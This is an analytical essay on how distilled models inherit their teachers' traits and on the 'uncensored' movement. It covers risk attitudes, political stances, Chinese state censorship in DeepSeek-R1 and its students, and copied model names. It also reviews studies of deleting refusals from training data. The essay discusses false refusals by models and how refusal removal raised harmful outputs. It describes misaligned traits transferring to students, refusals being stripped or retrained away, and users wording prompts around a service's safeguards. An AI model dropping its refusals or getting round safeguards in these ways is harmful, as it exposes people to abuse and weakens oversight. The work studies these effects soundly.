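The two datasets differ in their requests as well as their teachers, so the requests alone could have produced some of the difference. People who wrote to the chatbots in WildChat often wanted to discuss an issue. Alpaca's requests are machine-written tasks, and a task such as listing the benefits of renewable energy leads to a supportive answer whichever model writes the answer.

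The paper also concludes that later training on preferences, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, rarely changes the values set by fine-tuning. Its results are more mixed. Support on abortion rose by only 0.05 to 0.11 with three training methods, but support on climate change rose by 0.20 with one method and 0.27 with another, which is more than Alpaca had moved the small Llama on immigration.

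Bhatia and colleagues attribute the generally small changes to the preference data, in which the two answers usually differ in style but seldom in stance. They then made 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When they marked the supportive answer as better, direct preference optimisation, a common method, raised support for immigration by 0.53. A developer can therefore change inherited opinions after fine-tuning, but ordinary preference data may leave many of them unchanged.

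### Changing only the teacher

To isolate the teacher's influence, a researcher has to keep the requests the same and make sure one teacher isn't better at the task. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, did this with a trait they could control. They started with Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model, and trained two versions of it on 22 short scenarios. One version learned to accept a risk of harm to people to achieve an objective, and the other learned to avoid it. The original model served as a third teacher.

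All three teachers answered the same science and mathematics questions. Tang and Yen kept only questions that every version of the model had answered correctly at least once, and used one correct answer from each teacher for each question. The data contained no harmful requests or refusals. They fine-tuned three smaller models on each set of answers, two of them from outside the teacher's Qwen family. They then tested these students on ManagerBench, in which a model running an operation must choose between its objective and avoiding a stated risk of harm. The table shows how often the teachers and two of the students avoided the harm.

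| Model tested | Harm-accepting version | Original version | Harm-avoiding version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher itself | 24.9% | 50.6% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on its answers | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Granite-4.1-8B, trained on its answers | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

The students picked up their teachers' attitude to risk by training on correct answers to unrelated questions. A third student showed the same order. The effect was weaker when Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with a Mistral model as the teacher, and one student showed little difference. Refusals of plainly harmful requests didn't consistently follow the teacher in either experiment, so a student can inherit one kind of caution without the others.

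*Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) reports a related result for social bias. Fine-tuning students on text from an ordinary teacher reduced their bias, while text from a misaligned teacher increased it. The effect was much stronger when the teacher and student came from the same model family.

Neither experiment tested political opinions, and both used teachers that researchers had deliberately altered. They still make Rozado's suggestion more plausible, because they show that the choice of teacher can change a student's attitudes even when no request calls for an opinion. They don't show that ChatGPT's ordinary leanings were strong enough to spread in this way.

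### Recognising the Chinese state's positions

Some opinions are easier to trace to their source than a mild lean to the left. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote that Taiwan had been an inalienable part of China "since ancient times" and that complete reunification would surely come. Models from other countries rarely write this unprompted, so a student that does almost certainly learned it from a Chinese model or official Chinese text.

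Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 political questions to models from China and elsewhere. The Chinese models refused more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers. The gap was smaller on less sensitive questions. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tested ten models and found that the Chinese ones were more likely to refuse a request about China than an otherwise identical one about a foreign or fictional country.

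For at least one model, Qwen2.5, the cause seems to be what Alibaba did after pretraining rather than the pretraining text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes training the base model to reproduce the chat version's internal activations on harmless prompts. The two versions then matched on other subjects but remained far apart on sensitive questions about China. The same procedure with Llama 2 produced no such gap.

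Counting refusals misses much of this behaviour, because a model can also answer with official phrases. The behaviour also depends on the language of the question. According to *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), six of eight models that answered factually in English refused or steered the answer in Chinese. One of them, GLM-Z1, gave detailed, accurate answers to all 32 sensitive questions in English, including provocative ones about the Tiananmen Square massacre, but refused to discuss the subject in Chinese.

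### What DeepSeek's students inherited

DeepSeek trained six Llama and Qwen students on R1's output, and these students can be used to test whether political positions pass from teacher to student. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but that three American models did not treat as unsafe. R1 gave a stock answer favourable to China to 97.3% of the prompts and refused the other 2.7% outright. The researchers then gave the same prompts to other models.

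| Model | Connection with R1 | Censored answers out of 10,030 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | The teacher | 10,030, because of how the prompts were chosen |
| DeepSeek-V3 | A general model that contributed to R1's training | 1,344 |
| Six Llama and Qwen students | Fine-tuned on R1's answers | About 15 to 30 each |
| QwQ-32B | A separate reasoning model from Alibaba | 13 clear refusals |

The students' rates were between 0.15% and 0.30%, so they inherited almost none of R1's open censorship. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites this work as evidence that the behaviour transfers to models distilled from R1, but it appeared in only a few of every thousand answers from the students.

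Most of those few answers concerned Tiananmen Square. One question was about Tiananmen and "virtual citizen credits", and in its reasoning the student only introduced itself as DeepSeek-R1 and gave a stock refusal. Naseh and colleagues think it plausible that some censored answers had slipped into the distillation data.

There were probably so few because of what that data contained. R1 usually skips its chain of thought when it censors an answer, so its censored answers to political questions would have been of little use to DeepSeek, which was building a dataset to teach reasoning. The weak effect also suggests that R1's other answers didn't pass its censorship on to the students strongly. But the count covered stock answers and refusals, and could have missed a milder slant in a full answer. The prompts were also only in English, and the language of a question can change the result a great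 deal.

Naseh and colleagues then restored the missing material by adding up to 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 reasoning examples, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the mixture. With 30 added, or about 3% of the data, the student gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan (95.5%). With 10 added, the rate was 82%. When all 10 answers were the same refusal sentence, it was 98.5%.

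After the training, the student also censored more questions on sensitive Chinese subjects other than Taiwan, and it more often answered ordinary science questions without reasoning first, as R1 does when it censors. Its scores on mathematics and science benchmarks changed little. The starting model came from Alibaba and may already have treated Taiwan as a sensitive subject, so a Llama model might have needed more examples.

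Political positions seem to transfer much as refusals did in the experiments of Bianchi and colleagues. A student model can learn the behaviour when only a small share of its training data shows it, but may not learn it from hundreds of thousands of the teacher's other answers.

### Retraining R1

Perplexity, an American AI search company, made R1 1776 in early 2025 by further training R1 itself to remove the censorship, so the model is not a distilled student. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* points out that restrictions in a model's weights (its internal parameters) carry over to every copy and fine-tuned version. A developer who trains another model on R1's text can avoid the restrictions by choosing which text to use, but Perplexity had to train them away.

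Naseh and colleagues report that Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and trained the model on 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. Perplexity's *R1 1776* describes a test on more than 1,000 examples, in which people and language models judged whether answers were evasive or overly sanitised. It also reports that mathematics and reasoning scores stayed level with R1's. In Naseh and colleagues' independent test, R1 1776 censored none of the 10,030 prompts.

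Naseh and colleagues found a way to make the original R1 answer the censored questions, and compared 600 of its answers with R1 1776's. GPT-4.1 judged the original R1's answer more accurate in 58% of cases, and OpenAI's o3 in 62.5%. In one example, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of the manifesto Charter 08.

R1 evidently still had much of the knowledge it had been trained to withhold, and retraining it to speak freely may have taught it to assert things it didn't know. The study also found that in about 70% of comparisons, R1's answers were closer to those of OpenAI's o3-mini than R1 1776's were. Naseh and colleagues treat o3-mini as relatively unbiased, but agreement with it measures closeness to one American model. A developer who removes the Chinese government's positions must still decide what a fair answer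 is.

### Models that give another model's name

A student may also copy its teacher's name. If a developer forgets to remove an answer that begins "I am ChatGPT" from the training data, the student can learn to introduce itself that way. A wrong name is weaker evidence of distillation than it looks, though people often treat it as proof, as they did when xAI's Grok cited OpenAI's policy.

Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, asked each of 27 models up to 77 questions about its identity and found that seven gave wrong answers. They stopped testing a model after its first mistake, so a model that made one mistake counted the same as one that always gave the wrong name. Most of the errors were about who had created the model.

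Distillation is a poor explanation for some earlier cases of mistaken identity. Google's Gemini-Pro had claimed in Chinese to be Baidu's Wenxin, although there is little reason to think that Google trained it on Baidu's answers. GPT-4 had identified itself as GPT-3. Spark, a chatbot from the Chinese company iFlytek, had appeared to name OpenAI as its developer. iFlytek denied copying and blamed commonly used training data that contained references to OpenAI. By the time of the study, Spark always gave its own name.

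Li and colleagues compared the word patterns in the models' answers and found that the models that misidentified themselves wrote quite differently from one another. They concluded that the wrong names were hallucinations, not signs of copying. Their test is good evidence that these models were not another company's model with a new name. It can't rule out distillation, because a student trained partly on ChatGPT's answers could learn to call itself ChatGPT and still have a different overall style.

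A developer can also distil a model without passing on the teacher's name. Microsoft openly trained Phi-4 on data from GPT models, yet Phi-4 didn't have the highest score for identity slips in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025). It mostly attributed itself to Microsoft, or to Microsoft and OpenAI together. The paper also notes that models can pick up other models' output from the public web during pretraining, without their developers intending it.

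Bayes' rule shows how much a wrong name should change someone's mind. Let $D$ mean that the developer deliberately trained on another company's answers, and $W$ that the model gives that company's name:

$$\frac{P(D \mid W)}{P(\text{not } D \mid W)} = \frac{P(W \mid D)}{P(W \mid \text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)}$$

Suppose that 40% of deliberately distilled models slip in this way and 20% of other models do (both numbers are invented). A slip then doubles the odds of deliberate distillation, so someone who thought its probability was 25% should raise it to 40%. Slips probably become more common among other models as ChatGPT's answers spread across the web. Among distilled models, they become less common when developers delete rival names from the training data or add a few examples that give the model's correct name.

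For the same reason, a model giving its correct name is only weak evidence that it wasn't distilled from another model. Supporting an accusation of distillation, such as Anthropic's, requires evidence that someone collected the teacher's answers, which a model's account of its own origins can't provide.

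## The movement to remove refusals from datasets

In the spring of 2023, some users of ChatGPT's student models began deleting refusals from the models' training data, along with answers they considered preachy or biased. They trained new models on the rest and called them "uncensored".

### From ShareGPT to Dolphin

One of the early cleaned datasets came from the ShareGPT conversations behind Vicuna. A Hugging Face user called anon8231489123 uploaded it as "ShareGPT_Vicuna_unfiltered" and last updated it on 12 April 2023, about two weeks after Vicuna's release. "Unfiltered" described the answers its makers hoped to get from a model trained on the data, which they had filtered to remove refusals.

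On the Vicuna model's page, winglian asked which version of the ShareGPT data the developers had used, and whether they would consider releasing a model trained on the cleaned version. Another user replied that a volunteer had already made one, called vicuna-13b-free. It used the third version of the cleaned data, and people were discussing a fourth. An account called lmzheng then closed the thread without answering the request.

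Hartford, a former Microsoft engineer, adapted the program that had removed refusals from the Vicuna data and ran it on WizardLM's 70,000 examples. He explained the method in a post whose images date from 15 May 2023. By then he had released uncensored WizardLM models in three sizes, from 7 to 30 billion parameters, and an uncensored version of Wizard-Vicuna, another student model.

The developer finds as many refusals and moralising answers as possible, deletes them and trains the base model on the rest exactly as before. A deleted answer adds nothing to the fine-tuning loss, so training doesn't push the student to reproduce it. The developer doesn't write helpful answers to replace the deleted ones, so if the student later helps with similar requests, it does so by generalising from the answers that remain.

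Hartford quoted a puzzle from the WizardLM data as an example of what he wanted to delete. The user plays a spy who wants to hide the message "MEET ME TONIGHT" in the last letters of five quotations about success. The saved answer is a refusal to assist with "illegal or unethical activities, including espionage". This is a false refusal, since a word puzzle harms nobody. The puzzle is also impossible, because the message has 13 letters but there are only five quotations. A good answer would have pointed this out, but deleting the row removes the refusal without adding such an answer.

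Hartford's next project was Dolphin, an open version of Microsoft's Orca model. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the computing with a grant, according to 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI*, and Hartford said the firm had no control over the project. One Dolphin model used Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023. That month, the New York Times reported on the new chatbots and fears that they would spread child sexual abuse material, hate and lies. A summary by the First Amendment Coalition cites Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science, who warned that a propagandist could easily retrain one to produce endless variations on a false story.

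### Hartford's arguments and the objections to them

Hartford accepted refusals in popular public chatbots but opposed building the same restrictions into models that people download and run themselves. He used "alignment" to mean the refusals, moralising and opinions together, and wrote that OpenAI's alignment was "actually pretty good" for general purposes. He thought it was clearly right for public chatbots to resist questions about making bombs or drugs, and noted that this also protects the company legally and politically.

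He argued first that models trained on ChatGPT's output had taken on one company's American outlook, and that Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims all deserved models of their own. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a popular tool for removing refusals, made a similar argument in WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report. He objected that a very small set of companies decides what is acceptable, and warned that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power forever.

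Promising every interest group a model means promising one to violent groups too. Hartford published this objection himself. In *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, he asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to argue against his post, saying it would be more civil than his human critics, and then to reply to its own criticisms. The rebuttal includes the case of a hate group that wants a model to spread its ideology, and the reply is that law enforcement should deal with such groups. That may work for crimes the police can trace, but it doesn't help much with anonymous propaganda.

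The argument from culture also gives less support for removing refusals than it seems to, because deleting ChatGPT's refusals from a dataset doesn't produce a Muslim model or a Republican one. Somebody would still have to train a model on text with those values, as Rozado did when he moved GPT-3.5 Turbo to the political right.

Hartford's second argument, that alignment gets in the way of legitimate work, has better evidence. He mentioned novels with murderous characters, erotic role-play and plain curiosity about how a bomb works. Users gave similar reasons on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 of the forum's posts and their comments from 2023 to early 2025. Members called the filters of commercial models "paternalistic", wanted to set their own safety standards and used uncensored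 models for horror stories and erotic role-play. The researchers favoured posts with many comments, so the study shows which reasons people gave but not how common each was.

The main objection is misuse, and there is some evidence of it. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models. It classed 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The other 75% could serve good or bad purposes.

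An earlier survey, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), found a much lower share. Of the 229 such applications it examined, 14 (about 6%) were built for malicious services. All 14 were for sexual role-play or storytelling, a category that includes some of the uses Hartford considered legitimate, although one application imitated Hitler. The amount of misuse a survey finds therefore depends partly on whether its researchers share Hartford's view of what is legitimate. Neither figure measures how many people used the applications or what harm followed.

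It is also unclear how much of this misuse depends on removing refusals. Lin and colleagues note that criminals marketed a chatbot called WormGPT as running on GPT-J-6B, an older model that never had safety training. Hartford told 404 Media that the information is already in the base model. But fine-tuning makes that information much easier to obtain, and a model trained on the deleted refusals would have withheld some of it.

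False refusals don't by themselves justify deleting all refusals. A developer could delete the false refusal to the spy puzzle and keep refusals to help with fraud, but someone would have to judge each row, because a search for stock phrases doesn't separate the two. Hartford probably wouldn't have wanted this compromise anyway, since he argued that wanting to know how to build a bomb is different from building one, and that the knowledge isn't illegal.

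Eric Hartford's best-known argument for removing refusals is that he owns the computer the model runs on. He says his toaster toasts when he wants and his knife cuts what he wants, so the model should answer when he asks. Members of r/LocalLLaMA make a similar argument, comparing a restricted model to a knife too dull to cut.

GPT-4's rebuttal includes the objection that a toaster can't affect society the way AI can. The reply compares AI to cars, which people may drive as long as they follow the rules and are held responsible for breaking them. But this comparison supports GPT-4's objection, because drivers need licences and cars have number plates. A model running on a private computer has no equivalent of either, and its developer can't see what people ask it.

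Ownership is a strong argument when a refusal protects nobody, as with the spy puzzle, and a weaker one when the harm would fall on someone else. The hard case in between is when the owner is the person at risk. When 404 Media asked a Dolphin model how to commit suicide, the model first gave a warning and a helpline number, but it described several methods when the reporter insisted. Hartford wrote that he didn't want his model arguing with him, but a suicidal user might be better off with a model that did.

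### Alignment as a separate layer

Hartford's fourth argument was for what he called composability. He argued that developers should start with an unaligned model that follows instructions, then add whatever alignment they want. In the model card (the description that accompanies a published model) for QuixiAI's *WizardLM-13B-Uncensored*, he suggested training a small add-on with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The company hosting the model would choose the add-on. He told 404 Media that Catholic community services could then have one kind of AI and Planned Parenthood another.

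This is technically plausible, since Bianchi et al. and Xue et al. both took models that rarely refused and trained them to decline harmful requests. Those models also began to refuse harmless requests, but a student that inherits ChatGPT's refusals can have the same problem.

However, composability doesn't strictly require deleting anything, because a developer can also change inherited values after fine-tuning, as Bhatia and colleagues did with a model's stance on immigration. Starting without refusals may make this easier, but Hartford went too far in writing that there is nothing to build on without an unaligned model.

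The more serious objection is that the second step is optional. Hartford released the models without any safety layer. In his card for the 13-billion-parameter WizardLM, he warns that it has "no guardrails" and that users are responsible for what they do with it. An operator might leave the add-on out to avoid restrictions, or because they never thought about safety.

Lin and colleagues found that the erotic role-play service Muah.AI ran on two Dolphin models, which it had renamed so that users wouldn't recognise them. The service had reportedly hosted role-play scenarios involving child sexual abuse. The company did have its own safeguards, since it banned users from uploading such scenarios and had begun to remove them, but some users found wordings that got around the rules. A model that refused such role-play would at least have been a second barrier.

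Hartford conceded that public chatbots should have alignment, but once he had published a model, he could not control who turned it into a public service. Large hosts seem to have been cautious. *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, a survey by Sokhansanj (2025), found only one uncensored model among 529 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models.

### Is a cleaned model neutral?

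Hartford did not fully accept the assumption behind composability, that deleting the teacher's alignment leaves a nearly blank model. In the model card for cognitivecomputations' *WizardLM-33B-V1.0-Uncensored*, he wrote that LLaMA has "inherent ethical beliefs", so no model is "truly uncensored". He promised only that the model would comply more readily than the original WizardLM.

His point about LLaMA is plausible. A base model learns from text in which people condemn cruelty and warn each other about danger, and deleting ChatGPT's refusals doesn't remove any of that.

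ChatGPT's opinions also remain in the answers that the filter keeps, because an answer can be slanted without containing a stock phrase. Hartford said he removed biased answers as well as refusals, but a reader who commented on his post asked how he could identify bias automatically. The reader wrote that refusals are fairly easy to spot, but suggested that deleting "biased" answers would just push the model towards Hartford's own bias.

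The reader was right, and a short calculation shows why. Let $p_s$ be the share of answers on some topic that take stance $s$, which can be support, neutral or oppose, and let $d_s$ be the fraction of those answers that the filter deletes. The share left after filtering is

$$p'_s = \frac{p_s(1-d_s)}{\sum_{r} p_r(1-d_r)}$$

where the sum runs over all three stances. The mix stays the same only if the filter deletes every stance at the same rate.

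Suppose a dataset has 1,000 answers about a disputed policy, of which 600 are neutral, 250 support it and 150 oppose it. A filter deletes half of the neutral answers because they open with "As an AI language model, I do not have personal opinions". Of the remaining answers, 43% are neutral, 36% are supportive and 21% are opposed. The filter was meant only to remove boilerplate, but a larger share of the answers now take a side, and most of those still support the policy, as they did in the teacher's original output.

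If the filterer then deletes 100 of the supportive answers as biased, 150 are left on each side and the data looks balanced. If the filterer deletes 150 instead, the data leans the other way. Someone has to decide how many supportive answers were biased. Equal numbers aren't automatically fair, since on some questions one side has much better evidence.

In 404 Media's tests, two uncensored models contradicted each other. When the reporter asked why some races have lower IQs than others, Hartford's 7-billion-parameter uncensored WizardLM called the topic controversial, then said there was "some evidence" for the claim. Dolphin said that no scientific research supported it. The two had different base models and training data, so the test can't show what caused the difference. A user who wanted a neutral answer would still have had to choose between them.

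"Uncensored" is best understood as a claim about refusals. A model trained on the filtered dataset should refuse less often than one trained on the original, but its values still come from the base model, the teacher's remaining answers and the person who chose what to delete.

### How large the movement is now

Lin and colleagues found that the number of new uncensored models on Hugging Face grew from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. The rise began in the month the cleaned ShareGPT dataset came out, but LLaMA and the first student models built on it had also just appeared, so people had much better models to modify.

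Three surveys have tried to count the total.

| Survey | Data collected | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Up to July 2025 | Models judged to lack safeguards, including compressed copies | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | Up to September 2025 | Model pages matching terms such as "uncensored" | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Pages for models, copies and merged models, plus some harmful datasets | 12,360 |

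All three totals overstate how many distinct models people have uncensored. Lin and colleagues included base models such as Mistral-7B that never had safeguards to remove, and about three-quarters of their total were compressed copies. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which doesn't necessarily mean that anyone had removed refusals. 10a Labs classified the pages with a single pass of GPT-5 and didn't check its accuracy against human labels. It counted 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies, which let people run the models on ordinary computers. The copies also keep a model available after its original page is removed.

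Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads of uncensored models across 1,303 accounts, with five accounts responsible for about 61% of them. A single ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads at the time. Downloads don't equal users, since one person may download the same model many times, but the comparison suggests that uncensored models are a substantial niche and not the usual way people run open models.

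Only part of this activity comes directly from the 2023 datasets. Lin and colleagues identified 161 datasets with refusals and ethical content removed. Developers had named the training data for 637 models, of which 183 were trained on such datasets and the other 454 on data with harmful content. For most models, developers didn't name the data, so the true numbers are probably higher. Later work has mostly moved from editing the data to editing the weights of finished models. WYSU reported more than 6,000 such models on Hugging Face in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024.

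Dolphin has remained in use through this change. 10a Labs found it in 499 of the 1,643 GitHub applications, or 30%, more than any other family of uncensored models. It attributes Dolphin's lead mainly to convenience, because Dolphin is in the standard catalogue of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Hartford had wanted the companies that host models to choose what alignment to add. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned a version of Dolphin from him and sells it as uncensored.

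## What removing refusals changed in the trained models

A developer can test how refusals in a dataset affect a student model by deleting them and training the same base model again with the same settings. The new student should refuse less. It might also become more capable if the refusals had been interfering with its learning of other things.

People who released uncensored models in 2023 seldom reported how removing refusals from the training data changed them. The model card that cognitivecomputations published for its uncensored 33-billion-parameter WizardLM describes the filtering as "intended to reduce refusals, avoidance, and bias". It lists seven benchmark scores but no refusal rate, and no figures for the original WizardLM.

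### The "poison" experiment of 2023

In *The Poison of Alignment*, Bekbayev, Chun and colleagues (2023) compared models trained with and without refusals, but only on capability. They argued that refusals in an instruction dataset act like data poisoning, in which someone adds bad examples to training data to damage a model.

Their data came from GoatChat, a chatbot app with over 3 million users. They removed failed exchanges, chats in mixed languages and chats with little content, then merged the rest with Guanaco, a public instruction dataset. Deleting duplicates removed 17.4% of the data. Finally, they removed about a third of the dataset by deleting what they called aligned answers, in which the model was reluctant to give users the information they asked for. They considered most of these answers uninformative and noted that the requests were often not inappropriate.

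Two copies of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 were trained, one on the data with the aligned answers and one on the data without them. Both students were then tested on general knowledge (MMLU), varied reasoning tasks (BBH), programming (HumanEval) and reading comprehension (DROP).

| Benchmark | LLaMA 2 before fine-tuning | Trained with aligned answers | Trained without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45.94 | 45.63 | 49.31 |
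| BBH | 32.04 | 34.28 | 35.69 |
| HumanEval | 14.02 | 9.15 | 12.20 |
| DROP | 31.57 | 22.61 | 28.10 |

The paper reports improvements of 4–33%, but these percentages are relative to the lower score. The 33% gain, on HumanEval, is about three percentage points.

HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the student trained without aligned answers solved 20 and the other solved 15. Only problems that one student solved and the other didn't can help to tell them apart. If the two were equally good, each of these would be a coin toss, and the chance of one student winning at least $w$ out of $n$ would be

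$$\sum_{k=w}^{n} \binom{n}{k} \frac{1}{2^n}$$

The HumanEval gain could easily be luck. The probability depends on which problems each student solved, which the paper doesn't report. If the student trained on the filtered data solved five problems that the other missed, and the other solved none that it missed, luck alone would produce a result at least that lopsided about 3% of the time. If the split was ten to five, the figure is 15%. The MMLU gain is less likely to be luck because it amounts to more than 500 questions.

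LLaMA 2 solved 23 HumanEval problems before fine-tuning, and it also scored higher than both students on DROP. Fine-tuning on this data therefore made the model worse at programming and reading comprehension, though deleting a third of the rows made the decline smaller.

That could have happened even if refusals were harmless. Both students went through their data once, so the student with a third fewer rows also got about a third less training. Bekbayev and colleagues had noticed that training for more than one pass made the model worse, so deleting any third of the rows might have helped. The aligned answers do seem to have caused a disproportionate share of the damage, since removing them recovered about 60% of the loss on both HumanEval and DROP. But damage need not grow in proportion to the number of rows, and these rows were also uninformative, which could have caused harm apart from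 the refusals.

The filter probably also removed many answers that weren't refusals. Many UltraChat answers contain a disclaimer without refusing anything, and a filter that removes a third of a chat dataset may have deleted many answers like these. Bekbayev and colleagues don't explain how they identified aligned answers, and the data is private, so nobody else can check. They also reported no repeated runs and didn't measure how either student responded to harmful requests.

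To isolate the effect of refusals, a researcher would train a third student on the full dataset, minus other short, uninformative answers equal in number to the refusals, such as "You're welcome" or a request to clarify the question. If this student did as well as the one trained without refusals, the improvement would have come from removing empty answers or from training less. Training a fourth student with the same number of examples removed at random would separate those two explanations. Each version would need several runs with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples.

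### Later tests of the capability claim

Two later studies made similar comparisons on larger public datasets. Neither included this control, but if refusals generally make a dataset worse for training, removing them should still have raised the scores.

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the Tulu 2 mixture, which includes ShareGPT, OpenOrca and instructions made by WizardLM's method. The researchers then removed refusals with a keyword filter, which left about 300,000 examples, and trained the model again. They filtered out refusals because some answers to harmful requests began with a refusal and then complied, so a student could not learn a coherent way to refuse.

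*Tulu 3* (2024) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on a newer mixture, with and without the mixture's safety datasets. This is a less exact test of removing refusals, because the safety datasets also contain harmless requests with helpful answers, and the other datasets may contain refusals. The table shows how many points each score changed without the safety datasets.

| Benchmark | GoatChat and Guanaco | Tulu 2 mixture | Tulu 3 mixture |
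|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +3.7 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| BBH | +1.4 | +2.6 | +0.4 |
| HumanEval | +3.1 | +0.8 | −1.7 |
| DROP | +5.5 | Not tested | −1.9 |

The gain on MMLU, the most convincing result from 2023, did not appear in either study. Without the safety data, the average across the 11 capability benchmarks in *Tulu 3* fell from 57.1 to 56.5. Some of these changes are probably noise. Five runs of the 8-billion-parameter model that differed only in random seed had overall averages between 59.8 and 60.1, and individual benchmarks are likely to vary more than that.

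BBH rose in all three comparisons, so it is the best remaining evidence that refusals hurt performance. *WildTeaming at Scale* also added a new safety dataset, about half of it refusals, to its filtered mixture. BBH stayed at about 45 with 20,000 of the new examples, but fell to between 40.8 and 42.8 with 40,000 or more. MMLU hardly changed. A very large number of refusals may therefore make a student slightly worse at some kinds of reasoning, but this is much less than the general poisoning that Bekbayev and colleagues described. Their result is probably due in large part to a dataset in which a third of the answers were unhelpful.

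### When refusals do damage reasoning

Refusals can do much more harm when a developer trains on them separately. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) took s1.1-32B, a finished reasoning model, and trained it for five passes on 1,000 harmful requests, each answered with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and then a direct refusal. Harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8%, but average accuracy on three science and mathematics benchmarks fell from 63.40% to 32.49%, below the 40.76% of the ordinary chat model that s1.1-32B was made from.

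When Huang and colleagues used 1,000 refusals with longer reasoning instead, accuracy fell only to 56.31%, though the model still gave harmful answers 30.8% of the time. The loss of accuracy therefore depends heavily on the form of the refusals. The short refusals may have taught the model to stop reasoning early, which would hurt it most on hard mathematics. In a mixed instruction dataset, thousands of other rows would counteract this.

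Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that accuracy fell because the model was trained on text unlike its own. They had s1.1-7B, a smaller model of the same series, put the reasoning and refusals into its own words before they trained it on them. Training on the original short refusals lowered average accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%. With the reworded versions, accuracy fell only to 48.7%, and harmful answers on one test were still very rare, at 1.9% compared with 1.2% for the original refusals.

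The rewording recovered most of the lost accuracy while the model still learned to refuse, so refusing itself can't have caused most of the damage, but it is less clear that unfamiliar style did. When the researchers repeated the experiment with two other safety datasets, rewording raised accuracy by 21.2 points for one whose reasoning always follows the same three steps, but by only 3.4 points for one with more varied reasoning. Rewording helped most with the two datasets that use a fixed template, so the repetition may have been more harmful than the unfamiliar style. In *Refuse without Refusal*, uniform stock phrases also had worse side effects than varied explanations.

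### How often filtered models refuse

The Tulu 2 experiment measured safety as well as capability.

| Test | Trained with refusals | Trained without them |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to direct requests (HarmBench) | 20.8% | 59.1% |
| Toxic text about minority groups (ToxiGen) | 3.3% | 65.9% |
| Harmful XSTest prompts refused | 83.0% | 79.5% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts refused | 9.6% | 8.4% |

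Deleting refusals nearly tripled the rate of harmful answers on HarmBench and had a much larger effect on toxic text. The refusals had evidently made the student much safer, even though the researchers considered many of them incoherent.

Reducing false refusals was the most defensible reason for filtering, but in this experiment filtering reduced them only slightly. Of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, the student trained with refusals declined 24 and the student trained without them declined 21. Filtering a dataset with more false refusals might have helped more.

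The two students also refused almost the same number of XSTest's harmful prompts, 166 and 159 out of 200. This seems inconsistent with the HarmBench result, but the tests measure different things. On XSTest, GPT-4 counted an answer as a refusal if it warned that something was improper or suggested a safer alternative. On HarmBench, a separate classifier judged whether the answer was harmful. If a student warns the user and then helps, its answer could count as a refusal on XSTest and as harmful on HarmBench. This may not be the whole explanation, because the prompts also differ and the paper doesn't compare the answers.

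On HarmBench, the effect varied greatly by subject. Harmful answers rose from 0% to 71% for harassment and bullying, and from 31% to 77% for cybercrime. For copyright violations, they rose only from 31% to 34%, perhaps because a 7-billion-parameter model can't recite many protected texts even when it doesn't refuse.

In the category covering chemical and biological weapons and drugs, the rate rose from 7% to 55%. Von Recum and colleagues had found no refusals about such weapons in their collection from public datasets, which included ShareGPT and OpenOrca. If the Tulu 2 mixture also had few or none, the student must have learned to refuse these requests by generalising from refusals on other subjects. In that case, a developer who deletes refusals about ordinary matters may also remove protection against much more serious requests, even if no such requests appear in the data.

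*Tulu 3* also found that removing the safety datasets made the model much less safe, lowering its average score on several safety tests from 93.1 to 74.7. In both studies, removing these rows changed safety far more than capability. Bianchi and colleagues had earlier found that adding safety examples made LLaMA safer and left its benchmark scores almost unchanged.

### Why some refusals remain

Neither filtered model stopped refusing altogether. One likely reason is that a keyword filter misses refusals worded in other ways.

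Suppose a dataset of 300,000 answers contains 6,000 refusals, and a filter removes 90% of them (the numbers are invented). The 600 that remain are 0.2% of the original dataset. In the experiments by Bianchi and colleagues, 500 safety examples were enough to change a student noticeably, but they were mixed with only 20,000 other rows. It isn't clear whether the number of refusals or their share of the data matters more.

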